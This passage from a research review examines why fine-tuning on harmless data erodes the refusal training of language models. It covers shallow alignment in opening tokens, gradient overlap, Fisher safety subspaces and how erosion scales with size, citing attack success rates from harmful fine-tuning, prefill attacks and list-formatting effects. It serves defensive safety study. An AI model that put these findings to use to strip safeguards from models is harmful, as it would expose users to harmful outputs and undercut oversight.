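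Qi and colleagues suggest a reason for this. Chat models learn to open their replies to ordinary requests, with very high probability, with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The examples in these datasets go straight to the answer, and the model gives such openings a low probability, so the loss is high and the first updates are large. These updates change how the model begins responses in general, including refusals. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain how data unrelated to safety can affect refusals within a few steps. It also implies that harmless data would do less damage if the answers opened in the model's own style.

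### Protecting the opening

If refusals depend on the opening tokens, then preventing those tokens from changing much should preserve safety. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified loss:

L = −Σ (2/β_t) log σ( β_t log( π_θ(y_t) / π_aligned(y_t) ) )

Here y_t is the training token at position t, π_θ is its probability under the model during fine-tuning, π_aligned is its probability under the original chat model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant β_t sets how strongly the loss holds position t in place. In effect, the loss multiplies the ordinary gradient at each position by

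w_t = 2σ( −β_t log( π_θ(y_t) / π_aligned(y_t) ) )

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than in the original model. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely, the weight is 0.02 when β_t is 2 and 0.89 when it is 0.1. The probabilities of the opening tokens therefore soon stop changing, while the model continues to learn later tokens almost normally.

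The researchers also used warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. They tested the constraint and the warm-up separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with these attack success rates:

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary, with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
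| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Warm-up did nothing without the constraint when the data was harmful. With harmless data, warm-up alone worked almost as well as the two together, and on SAMSum the constraint did almost nothing without warm-up. Using the weak setting of 0.1 at every position also kept the rate on SAMSum down to 3.9%, but the rate reached 86.2% on the harmful examples.

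The experiment is therefore good evidence that the opening tokens matter in harmful fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence about benign fine-tuning. The results on harmless datasets show that large early updates cause most of the damage. This fits the hypothesis about "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but it also fits Kim and colleagues' simpler explanation that poor training settings are the cause.

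A different experiment supports the role of depth more directly. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which the response starts to comply with a harmful request and then switches to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The resulting model diverged more from the base model at later positions in the response, so its safety training reached deeper. After ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, its attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original chat model. After fine-tuning on the database queries, the rates were 3.8% and 15.4%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still raised the deeper model's rate to 55.2%. Depth appears to protect safety training against harmless data, but part of the benefit may come from the extra refusal training, which the original model did not receive.

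*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) protects particular tokens instead of positions. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely in Qwen2.5-7B cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%. With random tokens, the rate was 35.0%. During fine-tuning, they add a KL-based penalty for moving the 50 tokens' probabilities away from the original chat model's.

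They tested the method mainly on data that were 10% harmful. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on news classification, it reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 95.0% to 13.5%. The early-token constraint of Qi and colleagues reduced it to 45.5%. Focusing on a few tokens produced only part of the gain. Restricting the penalty from the whole vocabulary to the 50 tokens lowered the rate from 73.0% to 69.0%, and giving more weight to the most important ones lowered it to 51.5%. Adding reference probabilities that ignore the user's request brought the largest improvement, to 10.5%. Without harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate only from 7.0% to 8.0%, so the method had almost no erosion to prevent.

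### Why the rest of a refusal teaches a model little

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical explanation of why safety training stays shallow. It rests on autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to carry on a text in the way it has begun. A base model has this property on a set of requests x and responses y if, for every pair and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that

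p_base(y_(t+1) | x, y₁, …, y_t) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

In other words, after enough of the response the base model is nearly certain of each next token. A base model may give "I cannot" a low probability as the reply to a harmful request, but once those words are in place it can predict the rest of the refusal. Training changes a model little where its predictions are already right. Lyu and colleagues express this as a limit on the gradient of the next-token probabilities:

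‖∇_θ p_θ(· | x, y₁, …, y_t)‖ < C √(2ε) for all t > t_c

C is the largest effect the weights can have on the logits, the scores the model converts into probabilities. The limit is 0.2C if ε is 0.02, and 0.02C if ε is 0.0002.

A simpler calculation shows the same effect. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Suppose the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 5% and a later token 99%. The gradient sizes are then 0.95 and 0.01, so the gradient is 95 times as large for the first token.

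Lyu and colleagues extend the result from one gradient step to many, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each step makes the model slightly less certain of the later tokens, but the gradients from those tokens stay small if the learning rate is low enough. The maximum learning rate falls in proportion to the number of steps, so the theorem covers only training that moves the weights a limited distance. Long or aggressive safety training could in principle reach deeper into the response.

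Real base models are also much less certain than the definition requires. Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 50%, which is too low for the limit C√(2ε) to be informative. The gradient's norm can never exceed C/2, whatever the model predicts, so the limit is informative only when ε is below 1/8 and the next token has a probability above 87.5%. By the simpler calculation, a token with a probability of 50% still receives a push of 0.5, about half the maximum.

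Lyu and colleagues accept that the measurements support only a weaker version of their assumption. They point out that a refusal can continue in many equally good ways, which split the probability among them. The later tokens may therefore still produce sizeable gradients, but these would mostly affect the model's wording and have little effect on whether it refuses.

Bach and colleagues attribute the same pattern to gradient strength rather than the base model's confidence. In their account, early tokens receive strong gradients because every later prediction depends on them, while the signal from later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. Both explanations could be right, but only the one based on confidence gives a clear reason for the depth of safety training to change with model size.

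### What this implies for larger models

Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues predict how depth changes with size, but their arguments suggest that size alone should not make safety training deeper. If the training objective never rewards a model for abandoning a harmful answer halfway through, making the model larger does not add that reward, so a 70-billion-parameter model can take the same shortcut as a 7-billion-parameter one.

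Larger size might even keep safety training shallow. Larger models predict text better, so a larger base model should be more confident about how a refusal continues, which leaves less for safety training to change. For instance, if the average probability of the later tokens rose from 50% to 60%, the average push on them, which is one minus the probability, would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

Measurements of confidence suggest that this effect is small. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) calculated the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a model that is always certain has a branching factor of 1. On science and maths questions, the factor was 1.35 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 1.31 for the base version of Llama-3-70B, only 3% lower in a model with almost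 nine times as many parameters. These measurements did not cover refusals.

The same paper offers better evidence that the shortcut is available to large models. Yang and colleagues had the base Llama-3-70B answer general instructions, but whenever it gave no next word a high probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the word. Most of these words came early in the response, and they were enough to make the large model's output about as predictable as an aligned model's. The experiment measured predictability, not safety, but it shows that a few opening words can redirect a 70-billion-parameter base model.

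Safety training might instead reach deeper in larger models. A more capable model might learn from its refusals that certain content is harmful wherever it appears, while a small one learns only a stock phrase. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares the safety of models from several families, suggests that a model needs a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour. It also concludes that the alignment strategy matters more than scale alone, since models with the same base but different safety training often differed more than models from separate developers. Depth might therefore increase with size only among very small models.

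If depth stays about the same as models grow, shallow alignment gives larger models no extra protection, so the simplest prediction is that benign fine-tuning erodes safety about equally at every size. That prediction is weak because depth determines only how small a change is enough to undo a refusal. How much fine-tuning changes the opening tokens depends on the learning rate, the data and perhaps model size. A larger model could have equally shallow safety training and still lose less of it, because fine-tuning changes its opening tokens less. Such a trend would support the forgetting explanation without counting against shallow alignment.

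### The few measurements at different sizes

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, measured token by token how far the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat models diverged from an unsafe model, a 7-billion-parameter version that they had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. At both sizes the divergence was high at the start of the response and then fell, so the larger model's safety training was also concentrated in the opening.

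The divergence was larger for the 13-billion-parameter model, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that it resists harmful requests better. But they compared both chat models with the same unsafe 7-billion-parameter model. Models of different sizes make somewhat different predictions even when their training is the same, and this raises the divergence for the larger model regardless of its safety training. A fair comparison would compare each chat model with a base or unsafe model of its own size.

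A larger divergence also doesn't necessarily mean deeper alignment. Depth concerns how quickly the divergence falls, so a better measure would be late divergence as a share of early divergence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures from Bach and colleagues give 0.5/1.8, or about 28%. It would be good evidence that size adds depth if this share rose steadily across several sizes of one model family given identical safety training. Such measurements appear to be missing from the literature.

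Wang and colleagues provide indirect evidence from applying the early-token constraint of Qi and colleagues to three models fine-tuned on maths problems with 10% harmful data. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 34.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, 78.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 42.5% for Gemma-2-9B. The constraint was much less effective in the larger Llama model, possibly because that model's safety depended on more than the first five tokens of its response. But the larger model may instead have learned the harmful examples better, and the result for Gemma, which is larger still, does not fit a trend with size.

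*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that models of different sizes within a family are mostly about equally vulnerable when an attacker supplies the opening of the response, although in one family of reasoning models the larger ones are more vulnerable. This agrees with the prediction that size alone adds no depth, and it covers far more models than the comparison of two Llama-2 sizes. The evidence is still indirect, because the study measured how models behave after a given opening, not how much safety training changed their predictions at each token.

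### Reasoning may change depth more than size does

Most of these measurements come from models that answer immediately. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and developers can train them to consider whether a request is harmful before they respond. This spreads the effect of safety training over more tokens, so a large recent model might have deeper alignment than a small old one because of its training rather than its size.

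*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models by rewarding them for identifying harmful intent in their reasoning, keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, and making the two consistent. On safety data, the trained models' divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response instead of fading after the first few tokens. On general data, it remained low. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, but the paper does not report separately for each size how far into the response the divergence lasted.

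Even without reasoning, a change in training can add depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a curriculum that presents the training in stages. It measures depth by how much safety training reduces the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, standard DPO typically made each of those tokens about 27 times less likely, and the curriculum about 8,000 times. None of the size comparisons shows as clear a difference in depth.

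However, reasoning may not remove the dependence on the opening of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer. The aligned and unaligned versions diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the token where the model states its decision, and the divergence then faded. But the trained models also differed sharply from the base model at the first token, because they began with an assessment and the base model began with an answer.

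That first token could be a weak point in benign fine-tuning. A customer's examples usually contain answers without any safety assessment, so training on them could teach the model to skip the assessment. Safety training that is deep by every measure above might then still fail after a change to the opening. If so, reasoning models of every size would have the same weakness, and adding similar assessments to the customer's examples might reduce it. *ShallowDefend* does not test this.

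## Does the overlap between harmless and harmful gradients shrink as models grow?

Shallow alignment can explain why a small change in the weights is enough to undo a refusal, but not why training on recipes or sums should produce that change. One possible reason is gradient overlap, in which harmless examples push the weights partly in the direction that harmful examples would. This overlap need not shrink as models grow. A larger model has more directions in which its weights can move, but that alone would reduce the overlap only if fine-tuning moved the weights in random directions, and the evidence is against this.

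### Harmless examples that push in a harmful direction

Each training example has its own gradient, a list with one number for every weight. The cosine similarity of two gradients g and g′ measures how far they point the same way:

cos(g, g′) = (g · g′) / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖)

It is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If a model takes one small training step on a harmless example z, its loss on a harmful example h falls by approximately

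ℓ(h; θ) − ℓ(h; θ′) ≈ η g(z) · g(h)

A positive similarity therefore means that learning the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more likely, at least for that one step.

He and colleagues used this relation to search for damaging examples in harmless datasets. They took ten requests about illegal activities and paired each with both a harmful answer and refusals. They then scored every harmless example by

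score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_refuse

where g_harm and g_refuse are the average gradients of the harmful answers and the refusals. They scaled each example's gradient to the same length, because the raw gradients favoured short responses.

The 100 top-scoring examples did far more damage than random ones in Dolly as well as in Alpaca. Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 53.3% after fine-tuning on the top 100 from Dolly, compared with 8.2% for random Dolly examples. For the school maths problems in GSM8K, the rate was 53.4% with the top 100, 41.0% with a random 100 and 19.4% with the bottom 100. All three GSM8K sets improved the model's maths by similar amounts, so the extra damage did not come from learning more maths.

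Many of the top examples were lists or sums. To test whether the format itself was harmful, the researchers rewrote the answers to 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, sometimes by adding little more than "1." at the start. The attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Instructions for committing a crime are often numbered lists too, so training a model to open with "1." may make it more likely to begin a harmful answer that way.

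The measured similarities to harmful gradients were small (about 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and −0.04 for random selections) and matched the damage only loosely. Given their negative similarity, random examples should make harmful answers less likely, yet training on them raised the attack success rate from zero to 13.0%. Lists had five times the similarity of GSM8K, but 100 lists chosen at random from Alpaca did about as much damage (39.4%) as 100 GSM8K problems (41.0%). When He and colleagues ranked Dolly examples by similarity to harmful answers alone, the top examples gave a rate of 4.9% and the bottom ones 47.9%, the reverse of what they expected.

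The length of a gradient may matter as well as its direction. *Benign Samples Matter!* describes a way to find damaging examples without comparing them to any harmful data. It looks for outliers, meaning examples with unusually large gradients, using the score

log(g · g + 1) + log(|y| + 1)

where |y| is the length of the response. The second term offsets the tendency of short responses to have large gradients. An outlier moves the weights a long way, and this could damage safety even if only a small part of the movement is in a harmful direction.

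### Drift over a whole training run

A gradient at the start of training describes only the first step. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* follows the weights over a whole training run. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on 3,000 unsafe examples and used the resulting change in the weights as a danger direction, V. They obtained a safety direction in the same way, using DPO on safety data. To check the danger directions, they moved the weights along each one, and all three tested models became less safe.

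They then fine-tuned the original models on harmless data with LoRA and measured how far the weights had drifted along each direction:

p(t) = (θ_t − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its drift along the danger directions reached about 6 while its safety score (higher is safer) fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell to below 1. Drift along the safety direction stayed near zero throughout. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat also drifted towards danger on both Dolly and Alpaca. Qwen3-8B drifted further with more Alpaca data, from about 8 with 3,000 examples to 12 with 50,000.

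The late collapse would be expected if damage grows with the square of the distance moved, as in the approximation for forgetting. But the name "danger direction" may be too strong. The unsafe and harmless examples were both used for supervised fine-tuning, whereas the safety direction came from DPO. Harmless drift may therefore resemble the danger direction partly because any supervised fine-tuning moves the weights that way. Measuring the drift along a direction obtained from a second harmless dataset would test this, but the paper reports no such control.

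The researchers also used drift to score the risk of each example, based on how far a training step on it moves the weights towards danger rather than safety. They divided harmless data into five groups of 1,000 examples, from riskiest to safest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The attack success rate fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest in 10 of 12 tests. It did so in only one of six tests with the gradient score of He and colleagues, and in none with the outlier score. For Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on Dolly, the group that He and colleagues' score ranked riskiest had an attack success rate of 3.5%, while the group it ranked safest had a rate of 15.6%.

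This comparison favours the new score, because He and colleagues designed their score to pick out an extreme 100 examples, not to order a whole dataset. The researchers also computed the new score from partly fine-tuned models whose safety was especially sensitive to further drift, and sometimes switched to a different model when the first did not predict the damage consistently. Even so, the results suggest that overlap at the start of training is a weak predictor of the damage at the end. Guo and colleagues' finding that low-conflict data can still break safety supports this.

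### Why random updates would be safer in larger models

Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to changes in its weights. For a set of safety responses y to requests x, it is the matrix

F = E[ ∇log π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x)ᵀ ]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the response, and E is the average over the requests and the model's own responses. If the weights move by a small displacement Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

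½ Δᵀ F Δ

This has the same form as the approximation for forgetting, with refusals as the old task.

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability p = 0.9. Raising one weight by a unit changes the log-odds of refusal by 10, and raising another by a unit changes them by 0.1. For a single weight with effect k, the Fisher information is p(1 − p)k², which is 9 for the first weight and 0.0009 for the second. A small change to the first weight therefore does 10,000 times as much damage as an equal change to the second.

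Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define a model's safety subspace as the d directions with the most Fisher information. They then ask what would happen if harmless fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction. Take a random vector of length 1 in a model with n weights. Its n squared components add up to 1, and by symmetry each has an expected value of 1/n. The d components inside the safety subspace therefore have an expected total of

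E‖Pg‖² = d/n

where g is the random direction and P keeps only the part inside the subspace. For a subspace of 10 dimensions, this gives:

| Model size | Expected share of squared length | Relative to the smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 100% |
| 7 billion | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 21% |
| 72 billion | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2% |

Damage depends on the squared length of the part of the update that lies inside the subspace, so it would fall 48-fold from the smallest model to the largest and approach zero as models grew further. Springer and colleagues do not compare model sizes, but their formula implies this trend if the number of sensitive directions, their sensitivity and the length of the update all stay the same.

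The length of the update probably does not stay the same. Many fine-tuning runs, including those in the drift experiments, use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that each trained weight moves by a similar amount. If full fine-tuning moves every weight by a distance a, the squared length of the whole update is na². The expected part inside the safety subspace is then

(d/n) × na² = da²

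The number of weights cancels out, so even random updates would do about the same damage at every model size. The prediction that erosion vanishes as models grow therefore depends on both the update's direction being random and how its length changes with model size.

Springer and colleagues present the random model as a hypothesis to reject. Experiments have found that harmless fine-tuning causes large losses of safety in models with about 1.5 billion parameters, whereas the random model implies that it would hardly affect safety even at that size.

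### Are the measured similarities above chance?

Whether the similarities of 0.05 and 0.01 are negligible depends on how many dimensions the gradients have. Two random directions in n dimensions have a typical similarity of 1/√n, which is about 0.000012 for a model with 7 billion weights. A similarity of 0.05 would be about 4,000 times that chance level, and 0.01 about 800 times.

Researchers usually compress gradients with billions of entries before comparing them. They use random projection, which replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries. This roughly preserves the similarity between two gradients, but adds an error of about 1/√k, where k is the length of the shorter list. If k is 4,096, the error is about 0.016, so a similarity of 0.05 is only about three times the error, and a similarity of 0.01 is smaller than the error.

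He and colleagues do not state the dimension in which they compared gradients, but Springer and colleagues cite that work as an example of random projection, so the higher chance level probably applies. In that case, the figure for lists is moderate evidence of real overlap, and the figure for GSM8K is no evidence of it. The figure for random examples, −0.04, varied little between five samples, but this doesn't rule out a projection error. The samples came from the same kind of data, so their average gradients would be similar and the same projection would distort them in much the same way.

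The fine-tuning results are better evidence of overlap than the similarity scores. If the scores had been pure noise, the top 100 and bottom 100 examples would have done about the same damage.

### Why real updates are not random

Harmless and harmful examples pass through the same network, and this gives their gradients a common structure. Consider one of the network's weight matrices. For a single token, its gradient is

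G = δ vᵀ

where v is the input to the matrix and δ is the error signal, which records how the loss would change with the matrix's output. For two tokens with gradients G and G′, the similarity is a product:

cos(G, G′) = cos(δ, δ′) × cos(v, v′)

The overlap is therefore high when two tokens have both similar inputs and similar errors. For example, if the similarity were 0.5 between the inputs and 0.1 between the errors, the overlap would be 0.05. Harmless and harmful requests share a language, a chat format and much of their grammar, so their inputs are much more similar than random inputs would be. Their errors can also be similar, for instance when both answers begin with "1." and the model predicted a different opening.

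Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, measured the result after whole fine-tuning runs. They trained five models, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, on maths problems and separately on harmful answers. For each weight matrix, they took the main directions in which each kind of training had changed it and calculated

overlap = ‖Qᵀ R‖² / min(k_Q, k_R)

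The columns of Q and R are the main directions of the two updates, k_Q and k_R are the numbers of directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The measure is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide or one contains the other. For random directions it is max(k_Q, k_R)/m, where m is the number of rows in the matrix. The maths and harmful updates overlapped more than random directions would in all five models.

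The chance level in this measure depends on the size of a single matrix, which has thousands of rows, rather than on the model's billions of weights. Ten random directions overlap with ten others by 0.5% on average in a matrix with 2,000 rows, and by 0.125% in one with 8,000. Chance overlap therefore falls much more slowly with model size than under the d/n formula, and it may not fall at all if the number of directions that change grows in proportion to the size of the matrix.

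### How a path that starts out safe can bend

Even if the first harmless gradient is perpendicular to the safety subspace, later ones may not be. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero: a, which affects only the customer's task, and s, which affects refusals. Let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −a + c·a·s

At the start, the loss changes with a but not with s, so the first step leaves safety alone. But once a has grown, the term c·a·s means that lowering s also lowers the loss. With very small steps, after a short training time t,

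a ≈ t and s ≈ −½ct²

If c is 0.1, then s is about −0.05 at t = 1, −0.2 at t = 2 and −0.8 at t = 4. The damage to refusals grows with the square of s, and therefore with the fourth power of t, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

Springer and colleagues generalise this to a full network. If g is the first fine-tuning gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the weights move by

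θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½t² H g + O(t³)

where O(t³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as t³ when t is small. If g has no part inside the safety subspace, the first term does no harm. The second term can still have a part inside it. Let γ measure that part, with each direction weighted by its sensitivity:

γ = ‖F^(1/2) P H g‖

The weighted movement into the subspace is then about ½γt², and the damage is half its square:

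damage ≈ ½ (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

The result assumes that safety depends mainly on a few sensitive directions, that the first gradient is almost perpendicular to them, and that γ is greater than zero. The original model must also be at its best on the safety data, or at least meet a weaker version of this condition, so that small movements cause no first-order loss. The derivation also assumes continuous gradient descent over a short time, while real training takes separate steps with an optimiser such as AdamW.

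The proof also has a gap, because it estimates the damage only up to an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001, so the error could be larger than the effect. The gap closes if the first gradient leaves every safety prediction unchanged to first order, because the t³ term then disappears. But another t⁴ term remains, from the curvature of the model's own predictions, and it could increase the damage or partly cancel it. Fourth-power growth is therefore plausible under special conditions, but the proof doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will erode safety.

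If the first gradient has a part inside the subspace, the damage starts at once and grows with t². Two results suggest that this simpler case is common. In the drift experiments, the weights moved towards danger fastest at the beginning, whereas curvature alone would make them start slowly and speed up. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that the first ten steps caused most of the erosion on two harmless datasets. But neither study measured movement inside the Fisher subspace, so curvature may still contribute later in training.

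The fourth-power law does not include model size, n. Damage depends on γ, and the argument does not determine whether γ rises or falls as models grow.

### What the tests on small models found

Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated Fisher information from 100 safe responses, after projecting the gradients of each weight matrix to 4,096 dimensions. A few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity, as the theory requires. This is weaker support than it seems, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 sensitive directions, regardless of the model.

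They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and gave each resulting update ΔW an overlap score:

OS = (R ΔW)ᵀ F (R ΔW)

where R is the random projection. A language model rated the responses to AdvBench requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). These are the average ratings:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
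| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, top 100 from He and colleagues | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

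With full fine-tuning, the bad advice and the explicitly harmful answers had clearly higher overlap scores than SAMSum, GSM8K and the random Alpaca examples. But the score did not separate the top 100 Alpaca examples from the other harmless data, even though those 100 raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for the random ones. This is a serious failure for an account of benign fine-tuning, because the top 100 are the table's clearest case of harmless data doing unusual damage. Springer and colleagues suggest that the projection added too much noise or that Alpaca is too varied. GSM8K is also a problem for the score, since it had low overlap but did nearly as much damage to Qwen as the top Alpaca examples did.

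With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harm in either model. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which the original model's Fisher information does not capture. The LoRA results also count against their conclusion that erosion is unavoidable, because training Llama on SAMSum or GSM8K left its harmfulness at 1.10, no higher than before.

Doubling an update's length quadruples its score, so even where the score worked, it may have detected large updates rather than dangerous directions. The researchers also did not measure γ, which would have taken too much computation, or check whether damage grew with the fourth power of time. The experiments therefore test whether harmful updates reach sensitive directions, but not whether curvature bends them there. They also do not show a trend with model size, because the two models come from different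 families and the researchers gave them different learning rates.

### Is there a safety subspace to avoid?

The random model and the curvature argument both assume that a few directions in the weights are especially important for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether such directions are specific to safety. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful training should move the weights along them more than maths training does.

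The harmless and harmful updates had about the same share of their squared length inside the candidate subspace, and that share was no larger than in a random subspace of the same size. The candidate directions affected behaviour more than random ones did, but this was true of both good and bad behaviour. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers kept only the part of each update that lay in the top quarter of the candidate directions. The maths update then gave an accuracy of 21%, compared with 16–17% for the same number of randomly chosen directions. The harmful update gave a harmfulness rating of 3.29, compared with 3.05–3.11.

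They also removed the candidate directions from models trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy on maths. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the top half of the directions reduced harmfulness from 2.16 to 1.79 and accuracy from 60% to 52%. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at least as much, to 1.63–1.68, and reduced accuracy to 52–53%.

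Comparing the updates directly gave the same result. In the aligned models, the strongest overlap was between the maths and harmful updates, never between the harmful and alignment updates. In models the researchers trained only on safety data, the safety update overlapped most with the maths update. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety shares its directions with general learning. They found the same pattern in a model trained with DPO.

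These findings are compatible with the use of Fisher information, because a direction that is important for safety can also be important for other tasks. But they make it less likely that harmless training starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions, which the fourth-power law requires. If maths and refusals depend on the same directions, training on maths can damage refusals from the first step, even without the effect of curvature. The direction that harms safety may also be partly a general direction of learning, which would explain why harmless training drifts towards it.

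The study looked only for linear subspaces. Its smallest candidates contained 1% of the available directions, which is still dozens in a large matrix, so one of them could contain an even smaller safety subspace. Other researchers have found directions in a model's internal activations that strongly control refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues accept those results, but argue that controlling refusal in one fixed model doesn't show that safety has a separate subspace that survives further training.

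### What overlap predicts for larger models

Overlap could shrink or grow as models get larger. A larger model may represent harmless and harmful requests more distinctly, which would make the inputs they produce at each weight matrix less similar. Ramasesh and colleagues found less overlap between tasks in larger pretrained image networks. But a larger model may also better capture what different tasks have in common. If it represents following instructions as one general skill, fine-tuning on harmless instructions could affect its responses to harmful requests more strongly.

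Risk scores from smaller models give some indirect evidence. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports what happened when the researchers scored Dolly examples with Qwen3-8B and then used the same ranking to fine-tune larger models. The attack success rates for the five groups were:

| Model | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
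| Qwen3-14B | 55.1% | 22.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The ranking carried over to the larger models, so whatever makes an example risky at 8 billion parameters still matters at 32 billion. The riskiest group did less damage as size increased, but this could be because scores from the 8-billion-parameter model fit the larger models less well. The average across all five groups is less sensitive to that problem, and it also fell with size, from 24% to 21% and then 10%. In the same study, dividing Dolly by other ranking methods gave averages of 19% to 38% for Qwen3-8B, so the 32-billion-parameter model's 10% is below all of them.

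Larger models could show less erosion for reasons other than a smaller overlap. The researchers used LoRA with a rank of 8 at every size, so they trained a smaller share of the larger models' parameters. The larger models may also have started with a lower loss on Dolly, which would have made their updates smaller. And He and colleagues found more erosion in the larger of two Llama-2 models. Random Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate to 13.0% at 7 billion parameters and 28.8% at 13 billion, although the results varied widely between runs. The 100 examples they had selected using the smaller model's gradients also raised the larger model's rate, to 61.8%.

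Direct evidence would have to come from measurements like those of Ponkshe and colleagues, who plotted the overlap for each of their models, including Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They did not analyse how the overlap changed with size, and a fair comparison would have to account for the overlap expected by chance, which differs between the models' matrices. The gradient-overlap explanation is compatible with erosion that rises, falls or stays level as models grow, so it can't predict which will happen without measurements of the overlap across sizes.

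## What happens to safety at different sizes when the data are harmless?

Each explanation leads to an expected size trend only with the help of a further assumption. Rebound has its own row in this table because it reverses the forgetting prediction:

| Explanation | Expected trend as models grow | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | Erosion shrinks | Extra size protects refusals as it protects other skills |
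| Rebound | Erosion grows | Safety training only suppresses the tendency to answer harmful requests, and larger models preserve that tendency better |
| Shallow alignment | Erosion stays about the same | Safety training is equally shallow at every size, and fine-tuning changes the opening tokens equally |
| Gradient overlap | No fixed direction | Larger models may represent harmless and harmful requests either more distinctly or more alike |

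The researchers who proposed forgetting, shallow alignment and gradient overlap did not predict these trends themselves.

### Opposite trends in Qwen and Gemma

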